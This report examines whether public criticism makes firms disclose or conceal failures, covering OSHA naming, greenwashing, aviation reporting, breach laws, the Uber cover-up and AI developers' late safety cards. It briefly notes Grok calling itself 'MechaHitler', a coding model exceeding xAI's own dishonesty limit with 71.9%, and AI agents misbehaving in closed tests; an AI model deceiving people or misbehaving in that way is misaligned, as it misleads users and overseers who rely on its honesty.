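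The evidence on the named plants themselves is weaker. At later inspections, plants just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations than those just below it, which averaged 2.5. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference shrank to 0.6, which could be due to chance.

OSHA's inspectors found all these violations, so the companies did not have to decide whether to disclose them and could not have avoided publicity by staying silent. In the previous section's terms, the press releases made breaking the rules more damaging to a firm without raising D, the damage from coming forward. They are good evidence that naming improves conduct, but almost no evidence of how it affects firms' willingness to report their own violations.

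In the 2017 draft, neighbours of plants just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a serious accident (a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers) over three years, 47% below the comparison group's average. An employer can hardly hide a death, so the fall probably reflects safer workplaces. But employers who feared publicity could more easily have left hospitalisations unreported, and the figures combine deaths and hospitalisations.

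### Accusations of greenwashing

Campaign groups usually have to find their own evidence. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,211 allegations, made by 329 groups between 2011 and 2022, that 286 listed companies had made misleading or false claims about their environmental or social records. Nestlé faced the most allegations, with 77, followed by Coca-Cola with 70. More than half concerned consumer messages such as labels and advertisements, and fewer than 1% concerned sustainability or financial reports.

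Companies' shares fell slightly when they were publicly named, by 0.34% relative to the market over the three days around an allegation. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be a loss of $340 million. Shares fell by about 0.6 percentage points more when the allegation was about an environmental issue that matters financially to the company's industry.

Brendel and colleagues matched each accused company with up to three similar companies in the same industry that had not been accused, and compared the two groups from two years before the allegation to two years after. The table shows how the accused companies changed relative to the others.

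| Subject of the allegation | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|
| Climate | Direct emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 8–9% |
| Waste | Companies were 3.3 percentage points more likely to report efforts to reduce waste, but produced no less hazardous waste |
| Biodiversity | Companies were 8 points more likely to report on their impact and efforts to reduce it |
| Pricing | Companies were 4.9 points more likely to have a policy of competing fairly |

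Only the climate result shows a change in conduct, and it relies partly on data from the companies themselves. The emissions figures that Brendel and colleagues regard as most reliable come from companies' sustainability reports and similar disclosures, whereas government inspectors counted the violations in Johnson's study. The fall in direct emissions was clear in the year after the allegation but weaker the following year. Emissions from the electricity and heat that companies bought fell by about 10% and stayed lower, but some of that drop may have resulted from plans the companies already had.

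The emissions cuts were concentrated among companies with many investors from countries whose codes of conduct ask investors to press for sustainability. In Johnson's study, too, exposure had the most effect where a group with power over the company, in that case a union, could use it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that rising emissions in the companies' supply chains almost entirely offset the cuts. The 2026 version finds no reliable increase, but it counts only suppliers' emissions, not those from the use of the companies' products.

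According to the abstract of *Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims*, a first version of the study, companies accused over environmental claims later disclosed less environmental information, though the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. The abstract of a revised version, *The Value of NGOs in ESG*, leaves the finding out, and the 2026 paper does not list it among its conclusions. The waste and biodiversity results point towards more reporting instead. The early result is therefore weak support for the claim that shaming leads firms to hide information.

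The 2025 version found that the accused companies responded in the press to only 10% of allegations. They conceded something in 4% of cases and resisted in 6%. Company responses are also rare in the AI Incident Database. Brendel and colleagues think companies stay silent to avoid drawing more attention.

### Keeping quiet about good work

A company may also respond to the risk of accusation by choosing not to publicise its real environmental achievements, which researchers call greenhushing. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* cites a World Economic Forum report that found nearly a quarter of 1,200 companies did not publicise their science-based targets for cutting emissions.

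The paper explains greenhushing with a model in which investors can't see how well a company manages its environmental affairs, so they guess from its projects. The more the company says about those projects, the more likely outsiders are to examine it. A well-run company usually passes, and a badly run one passes less often. Badly run companies copy the publicity of well-run ones to avoid revealing how they are run.

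The table shows the model's results for invented inputs, in which a well-run company passes 90% of the time and a badly run one 45%. The last column shows the level of publicity that is best for a well-run company, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum).

| Investors' confidence that the company is well run | After it passes | After it fails | Best amount of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% | 0.07 |
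| 40% | 57% | 11% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 95% | 62% | 0.01 |

A company that investors already trust gains 5 points by passing an examination and loses 28 by failing, so it keeps quiet. A company with middling standing gains the most from being examined. Well-regarded companies are also the ones that go silent in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing.

Data on 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022 fit this prediction. Companies reported more as they did more, but only up to a point, and the most active ones reported less. Companies with strong reputations started to hold back sooner. The data cover only what companies did and what they reported, so fear of accusations is an interpretation. The most active companies may also feel less need to advertise.

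Greenhushing hides good news rather than bad, but it is still relevant to AI incidents because a developer that stops describing its safety work gives outsiders fewer claims to check. If the developer of the hospital assistant never mentions its weekly log reviews, nobody will ask about the results.

### Scores that the people being scored can change

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of hospitals and individual surgeons for heart bypass operations. State officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that such adjustments miss. They can therefore improve their scores by turning away the patients most likely to die, as well as by operating better.

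David Dranove and colleagues, in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), compared elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. They found that surgeons shifted towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals were better matched, but overall, treatment cost more and patients fared worse, especially the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run. Supporters of the report cards point out that New York's death rate after bypass surgery fell substantially in those years.

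The hospitals also supplied the data used to adjust their death rates for how sick their patients were. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled between 1989 and 1991. Patients are unlikely to have become that much sicker in two years. Some hospitals may have started keeping better records, but recording more illnesses also made their adjusted death rates look better.

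American employers write their own injury logs too. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) used several sources of data from Michigan to estimate that the official national survey, which relies on those logs, missed about two-thirds of work-related injuries and illnesses. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners surveyed for a 2009 US Government Accountability Office report said they had been pressured to undertreat workers in order to hide or play down an injury.

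Firms have reasons other than publicity to keep injuries off the log. A high injury count can make insurance more expensive, cost managers their bonuses and attract inspectors, and many workers don't report injuries to their employer. So under-recording doesn't show that shaming makes firms hide failures, though it does show that records can be incomplete when the people who keep them might be embarrassed by them.

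### Shaming that lets the offender back in

Critics also differ in how they treat a firm after naming it. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite built a theory on this difference in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). Reintegrative shaming condemns what someone did but still treats them with respect, and it ends with a sign that they are accepted again. Stigmatising shaming condemns the person and keeps labelling them an offender. Braithwaite argued that reintegrative shaming reduces offending and stigmatising shaming increases it, because people who are cast out have less to lose and turn to one another. The research on reparability gives this view some support, since ashamed people tend to make amends when they can see a way to restore their standing.

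Toni Makkai and Braithwaite tested the theory on organisations in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994). They asked Australian nursing-home inspectors about their attitudes to homes that broke the rules, then checked how well the homes complied at the next inspection, about two years later. The analysis covered 129 homes.

Compliance improved at homes whose inspectors strongly disapproved of failures but believed in treating staff with respect. It fell by about as much at homes whose inspectors disapproved and stigmatised, and also fell where inspectors were understanding and expressed little disapproval. Differences this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = .03).

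On this evidence, tolerance alone works no better than harshness. But Makkai and Braithwaite measured what inspectors believed, not what they told the homes, and the inspectors spoke to managers face to face rather than through a newspaper. As in the OSHA study, inspectors could see the failures for themselves, so the study didn't test whether homes would report them voluntarily.

Later tests of the theory have mostly involved individuals, with mixed results. Kristina Murphy and Nathan Harris (2007) surveyed 652 Australians whom the tax office had caught in tax-avoidance schemes. Those who felt the office had treated them in a reintegrative way were less likely to report evading tax later. Ekaterina Botchkovar and Charles Tittle (2005) questioned 224 people in a Russian city and found that both kinds of shaming were associated with a greater expectation of offending. Reintegration may work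 better when the shamer has a continuing relationship with the offender, as a nursing-home inspector does.

### Who holds the information

Public naming improved conduct most clearly when someone outside the firm had found the failure. OSHA's inspectors counted the violations, so a plant could improve its count only by becoming safer, or at least looking safer on the day of a visit. A hospital could improve its score by changing which patients it treated and what it wrote about them. The same pressure can therefore improve conduct in one industry and make records less accurate in another.

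A legal duty to publish can put firms that hold their own information in a position more like that of the OSHA plants. Brendel and colleagues describe how the charity ActionAid pressed companies in Britain's FTSE 100 share index to obey a rule requiring them to list the locations of their subsidiaries. The campaign made the companies more candid because the rule defined a complete answer and anyone who checked could see a gap. Brendel and colleagues also cite research on American fracking companies, which had to disclose pollutants in water. It found that companies cut pollution more where local campaign groups watched them closely.

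No inspector counts most AI incidents in closed tests, and no rule requires a list of them in which a reader could notice a gap. Outsiders therefore depend on people inside the company to disclose them. Brendel and colleagues identified the source of 41 of the greenwashing allegations, and 56% of those came from leaked internal documents.

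## Do firms report more when reporters are protected or when hiding is punished?

When outsiders can't see a failure, the authorities can try to get insiders to reveal it by protecting people who report failures or punishing people who hide them. American aviation has relied on protection for fifty years, while the law on data breaches relies mostly on punishment.

### How American aviation protects reporters

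On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

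The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975. It then asked NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports, because NASA can't fine anyone or suspend a licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anybody else can use it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

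1. The reporter sends NASA a form online or by post. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, without naming the reporter.
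4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details.
5. NASA sends the strip back as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
6. NASA destroys the original report. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If it learns of the same mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the reporter broke the rule inadvertently, has no other recorded violation in the past five years, and has the receipt to show they filed within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence.

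A pilot therefore loses almost nothing by filing a report, and is better off for having filed if the FAA later discovers the mistake. In the disclosure threshold, D is close to zero, so reporting makes sense even when discovery is unlikely. The promise is also credible. NASA bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline, and the FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

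### What the number of reports shows

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports.

| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Early years | about 400 |
| 2014 | 7,508 |
| 2019 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
| 2026 | generally over 10,000 |

These counts are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. Reports fell by 39% in 2020 because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became safer. The growth since the 1970s could reflect more flying, easier online filing, greater trust or more mistakes. Airlines can also now send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and mechanics filed 260, but these figures don't show which group makes mistakes more often.

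The FAA warns that the reports are generally unsuitable for measuring trends. NASA doesn't investigate most of them, and some people may file mainly to reduce their own blame, although the FAA considers this increasingly rare. The reports are useful for finding hazards, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts based on them.

The totals also can't show how many people would have reported without protection. Denmark offers a better test, because its parliament changed the rules for aviation in 2001. Air traffic controllers had risked punishment for reporting their own errors. The new law gave them confidentiality and immunity, but it also made failing to report an offence. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, said that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Some of the rise may come from kinds of event that controllers had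 not previously had to report, but an increase this large is hard to explain unless they also became more willing to report. Because Denmark introduced protection and punishment together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

### Nuclear plants and hospitals

American nuclear companies protect one another's secrets rather than individual reporters. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies inspects and grades each plant. INPO doesn't publish the results. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how chief executives learned one another's grades at an annual meeting. The plants' joint insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

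The executives of a badly run plant therefore face shame in front of people who know the business and will see them again next year. Their peers have good reason to care, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. No journalists attend, so a plant manager can show the inspectors a fault without it being reported in the newspaper.

This candour leaves the public less informed. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. According to Rees, INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, but people living nearby had no way of knowing. A campaign group had already sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them confidential, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop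 providing such material voluntarily.

But INPO works alongside the NRC, which stations its own inspectors at every plant, requires companies to report significant events, and publishes most of those reports. A company that told its peers about a fault but hid it from the NRC would be taking a large risk.

Denmark extended its aviation approach to hospitals in 2004. Under its Patient Safety Act, frontline staff must report harmful events, and employers, health authorities and courts can't punish them for reporting. Hospitals must act on the reports, which go to the national authorities without names so that other hospitals can learn from them.

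An American study shows how much such systems can miss. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department reported on harm to Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. Reviewers independently identified harmful events from medical records, and investigators then asked the hospitals which of these events had reached their own incident reporting systems. Only about 14% had. Staff had not thought of around three-fifths of all the events as something to report. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

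Immunity can help only with the second group, because the nurses and doctors in the first were not deciding whether to hide anything. Similarly, an engineer who thinks an AI agent's odd behaviour is an ordinary bug won't report it to an incident system, however well the system protects her.

### Protecting a company is different from protecting a pilot

A pilot who reports drifting off course gained nothing from the error and was probably the person in most danger, but a company may profit for years from the practice that caused a failure. If it could avoid all penalties by reporting, it would have less reason to prevent the next failure, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers. Hundreds of thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a report with the name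 removed would often still identify the developer.

The FAA treats companies differently for this reason. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) lets manufacturers report their own apparent violations directly to the FAA, which knows who they are. Under the FAA's similar programme for airlines, a company avoids a fine only if it comes forward before the agency finds out, stops the violation and agrees to a lasting fix. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) falls between the two kinds of protection. Employees report through a programme at their own company, and the usual response is training or another correction instead of punishment.

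Protecting reporters at one company may not reveal crucial facts held inside another, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. After the first crash in October 2018, an American airline captain used NASA's reporting system to complain about the aircraft's flight manual, calling it "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". A second aircraft crashed in March 2019. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Only people at Boeing could have reported that deception.

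### Laws that punish hidden data breaches

Data breaches resemble AI incidents more than pilots' errors do, because the organisation that knows about the failure is usually a company with a reputation to protect. California's breach notification law, in force since July 2003, requires companies to tell residents when an unauthorised person has obtained certain unencrypted personal data, such as a name together with a driver's licence number. Every other US state had a similar law by 2018, though many let a company stay silent if it concludes the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. The EU goes further, requiring companies to notify a regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

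One of the first big cases shows that breach notification laws can make companies disclose incidents. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their data, as state law required. It had no legal duty to notify anyone else, but publicity and an outcry from other states led it to notify roughly 110,000 more people.

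Since December 2023, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has also required listed companies to publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company. A company can delay the notice only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

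The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, so a slow decision postpones the notice. The SEC requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay. Some companies used the new notice for incidents they had not judged material, which the rule did not require, and in 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different heading for those.

The SEC has also punished vague wording under older rules. In October 2024 it fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already broken in. Meta's filing that mentioned AI agents only as a risk was worded similarly, though no regulator has treated it as an offence.

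The future of the SEC's rule is uncertain. Financial industry groups have petitioned the agency to drop the four-day notice, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects the responses. One of the groups' arguments is that criminals use the rule to threaten companies. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had not disclosed the attack. RANE, a risk consultancy, suggests that weaker enforcement could lead some companies to spend less on security.

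### Uber's second breach

In 2014 a hacker stole data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers. When the theft became public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, began investigating how Uber protected its data. Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer, and he helped the company respond to the FTC.

In November 2016, ten days after testifying to the FTC under oath, Sullivan learned that hackers had broken into Uber again through the same weakness. They had taken records on about 57 million users and drivers, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. He told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", and that the news would look very bad after what Uber had told the FTC.

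Sullivan's team tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. To hide the breach, the team described the payment as a reward under Uber's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws.

Uber kept the hack secret for a year. In 2017 it appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan told him about the hack but claimed that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and told the public.

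A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a felony committed by someone else. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that future offenders should expect prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), rejecting his argument that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. Sullivan also argued that he personally had no duty to inform the FTC, but the court found that this made no difference because the jury must also have concluded that he caused Uber to break its own duty. The court refused to rehear the case in November 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June.

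Uber itself avoided prosecution. It admitted the concealment, and prosecutors gave weight to the new management's prompt investigation and disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Pact With DOJ Over Data Breach* (2022). But Uber had already paid $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia (Department of Justice, 2022), and the FTC had tightened its settlement with the company.

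Uber hid a second breach because of scrutiny over the first, much as people who worry about shaming would expect. But the scrutiny that frightened Sullivan was an official investigation in which he had testified under oath, and bad headlines alone might have had less effect. Uber disclosed the second breach a year later, when its press coverage was no better. Its new chief executive had not testified to the FTC or approved the payment, so he could disclose the breach without incriminating himself.

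The charges against Sullivan also depended on a federal investigation of Uber that was already under way and a felony by the hackers that he could conceal. Many AI incidents involve neither an investigation nor a felony. If an AI agent misbehaves in a closed test and no agency is investigating the developer, an executive who hides the event may not commit either of the crimes Sullivan was charged with.

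### What share prices suggest about hidden attacks

The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne collected 276 cyberattacks on American listed companies between 2010 and 2015 to estimate how often companies behave as Uber did. Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks before outsiders discovered them or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company knew of the attack and stayed silent until someone else revealed it. Companies described the other 86 as immaterial or did not respond to reports of them.

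In the month after news of a cyberattack, a company's shares fell by 0.72% on average if it had disclosed the attack itself and by 3.56% if outsiders had exposed it, according to the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). They take the gap as evidence that companies hide their worst attacks.

They then used Dye's idea that investors can't tell a silent company with bad news from one with none. The argument has three steps:

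1. Investors who hear nothing still suspect that there may have been an attack. They mark the shares down by the probability they give to a hidden attack, multiplied by the average damage of hidden attacks, which the researchers put at 3.56%.
2. A company discloses an attack only if the damage is smaller than this markdown. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and that limit, the limit is twice the average, or 1.44%.
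3. At the limit, the probability multiplied by 3.56% equals 1.44%, so the probability is about 40%.

On this estimate, companies disclose an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40% chance that one has happened. The figure assumes an even spread and that the exposed attacks are typical of those nobody found. Part of the 3.56% may also be a penalty for the cover-up. If so, the true damage from hidden attacks is smaller, and the probability is higher than 40%.

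The same prices give a rough idea of when hiding an attack pays. If every attack were equally bad, a company would lose 0.72% of its market value by disclosing and 3.56% by being exposed, so hiding would pay only if the chance of exposure was below 20%. But hidden attacks seem to have been worse. Where companies later published an estimate of the damage, it averaged 1.81% of market value for hidden attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, about three times as much. If disclosing a hidden attack would also have cost three times as much, or about 2.1%, hiding it would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below roughly 60%. That adjustment is based on only 13 hidden and 19 disclosed attacks, and the difference in damage could be due to chance.

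An average of 9.9 financial analysts followed companies that hid attacks, compared with 14.1 for companies that disclosed them. This suggests that outside scrutiny makes companies more candid, although larger companies attract more analysts and differ in other ways. The researchers think fear of lawsuits is probably the reason for most silence. Yet companies in high-tech industries, which face more lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. Both could be true if companies get sued whether they disclose an attack or are caught hiding it, but investors sue more aggressively over a cover-up.

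Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later studied whether managers traded their company's shares before disclosing an attack. Managers were less likely to do so when state law clearly required them to report attacks than when the decision was left to their own judgement. The study measured trading rather than disclosure, but it suggests that managers take a clear duty more seriously than a vague one.

A more direct estimate of under-reporting came from the FBI. From July 2022, its agents had secret access to the computers of Hive, a ransomware gang that locked victims' data and demanded payment, so they could see whom it had attacked. When the FBI announced the operation in January 2023, its director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of the victims had reported a problem to law enforcement. Some of the others may have told customers or investors, but they did not report to law enforcement,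 which could have helped them without their having to tell the public.

### Countries that reported outbreaks

Those who report can also be penalised. In September 1994, India reported an outbreak of plague centred on Surat. International rules required it to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). Other countries suspended flights and banned Indian goods, including some that could not spread plague, although the WHO advised against such restrictions. Just over 50 people died, while common estimates put the economic loss at around $2 billion. However, India could hardly have hidden the outbreak, since hundreds of thousands of people fled Surat and the press covered it heavily.

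Public health researchers often cite the episode as a reason governments delay reports or use milder names for diseases. Several countries have reported cholera as "acute watery diarrhoea", for example. But many governments also fear losing tourists or looking incompetent, so it is hard to say how much of this comes from seeing what happened to India.

South Africa is a clearer case, because its scientists revealed something that other countries had not noticed. On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, to the WHO. Within days Britain, the United States and many others restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's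 announcement, so a country that had looked less carefully or reported more slowly avoided the restrictions.

South Africa kept reporting. In April 2022 its scientists announced two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5. But one country's behaviour over five months can't settle the question, and the new variants did not bring comparable travel bans, so the second announcement did much less harm. The scientists also had different incentives from the government. They earned professional credit for a discovery, while airlines and hotels bore most of the cost.

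The WHO's members had tried to discourage governments from hiding outbreaks after China concealed the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003. The revised International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, let the WHO act on information from sources other than governments, including news reports, and ask the country concerned to confirm it. They also tell other countries not to restrict trade and travel more than necessary, but the WHO can't punish those that do. The rules therefore made outbreaks harder to hide, but governments that reported them still couldn't count on fair treatment.

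### What each approach needs

Protection works best when the people who receive a report can't punish the person who wrote it, as with NASA. It also needs firm exclusions, or careless and dishonest people will use it to escape responsibility. Immunity is useful only if the reporter might otherwise be caught. A pilot who is certain that nobody will notice a mistake has no penalty to avoid, and reports it only out of concern for others. Many people in aviation do report for that reason, but a company's lawyers are less likely to.

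Punishing firms for hiding incidents requires a clear definition of what they must report, because firms will use any room for judgement to avoid reporting. It also requires a realistic chance of discovery. If disclosing an incident does a developer 10 units of harm and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering it, exposure must do more than 200 units of harm in total to make hiding the worse choice. If the chance is 25%, the threshold is 40. Firms must also be required to keep logs, or they can avoid penalties by not looking for incidents.

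A regulator can protect the engineer who reports the deleted appointments and still punish executives who bury her report, much as Danish law protects air traffic controllers who report and penalises those who don't. Protecting her could also make her employer more likely to be exposed. Data breaches come to light because customers, criminals and card companies know about them, and any country with a good laboratory could find Omicron. In a developer's closed test, its own staff are the people most likely to know about an incident, so a channel that lets them report to someone outside the company may be the nearest substitute for an inspector.

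## How have AI developers responded to criticism of their safety documents?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, usually release a system card with each major model. The card, which some companies call a model card, describes the model's safety tests and their results. Outsiders can't count the incidents in a developer's closed tests, but they can see on the day of release that a card is missing, so critics can criticize the omission without needing a leak.

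In early 2025, publication of the cards depended mainly on developers' promises, which Nolan and Kahn (2025) describe in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other developers pledged to report on every major public model more powerful than the state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish their models' capabilities and risk assessment results, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing the risks.

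### Google's late card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no model card. The newsletter Transformer, in *Google breaks its promises*, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement didn't mention safety. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the model had no report because it was "experimental", and that Google would publish a card when it launched the production version. But according to TIME, Google had already rolled the model out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

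Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was eight pages long by TIME's count, with only a brief section on safety tests, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in the model's abilities in areas such as hacking.

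Google might have published all this anyway, since it had said a card was coming. But in May it was still promising to publish a fuller report when the final version became available. The first card therefore seems to have come out before the production launch that Doshi had tied it to, and criticism is a likely reason.

Google was slower to say who else had tested the model. The April document mentioned outside testers without naming them, and the company didn't answer reporters who asked whether government institutes had been involved. On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. A spokesperson then told TIME, five months after the launch, that Google had shared the model with three named companies and, only after the public release, with the UK AI Security Institute, a government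 body that tests AI models.

The letter also asked Google to treat any public release as deployment, set a timetable for future reports and name its testers each time. Google replied that it was already fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

### OpenAI's model that needed no card

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". The argument has some force, since OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks and the White House pledge covered only models that went beyond the state of the art. But it left OpenAI to decide which of its models counted as frontier models, just as Google had classed a publicly available model as experimental.

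About a month later, on 14 May, OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website it promised to update periodically. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025), OpenAI said it was sharing "a subset" of its results. The hub included some unflattering scores. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists prompts designed to bypass its safety rules, behind o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*, 2025).

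OpenAI presented the hub as an effort to communicate proactively and did not mention its critics. It was also adding GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT at the time, after first planning to offer the model only to software developers, so it had a new audience to reassure. That summer, it published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day it released the model, as it had for other recent launches.

### xAI starts publishing

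xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. It had not published one for earlier versions either. xAI didn't respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI publicly called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation "reckless", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

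xAI was much more forthcoming about failures that users had already seen. Shortly before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised. When Grok 4 showed similar problems, the company explained the causes. Asked for its surname, for example, the model searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI also posted the changes it had made to the model's instructions. So it disclosed what it could no longer hide, and kept quiet about tests that only its own staff had seen.

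xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about six weeks after the release. On 29 August TIME reported that no safety report existed yet, so either the magazine missed the card or xAI posted it later than the date suggests.

Also in August, xAI published a safety framework that set a 50% limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test. About a week later it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card reported a rate of 71.9%. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's explanation that this was not a serious concern because it didn't expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant. The Information ran the headline *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (Drew). Critics used the figure xAI had published to show that it had exceeded its own limit.

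xAI kept publishing model and system cards despite the criticism, releasing the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* in September 2025, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* in November 2025 and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* in April 2026.

By then developers also had a legal reason to publish. In late September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety information and follow their own safety policies. xAI (2025) stated in the December version of its framework that it complied with this law. The law could also make publishing an honest card riskier. If a developer now published a result as far over its own limit as 71.9%, a regulator could treat the card as evidence of a violation. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend looser limits or fewer tests.

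The company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, its first release since going public, on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken California's law by not publishing the required reports alongside the model (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days after the launch.

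| Model | Release | First safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | Card | 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Short card | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Scores on a website, no card | About a month |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card | About six weeks |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Card | 6 days |

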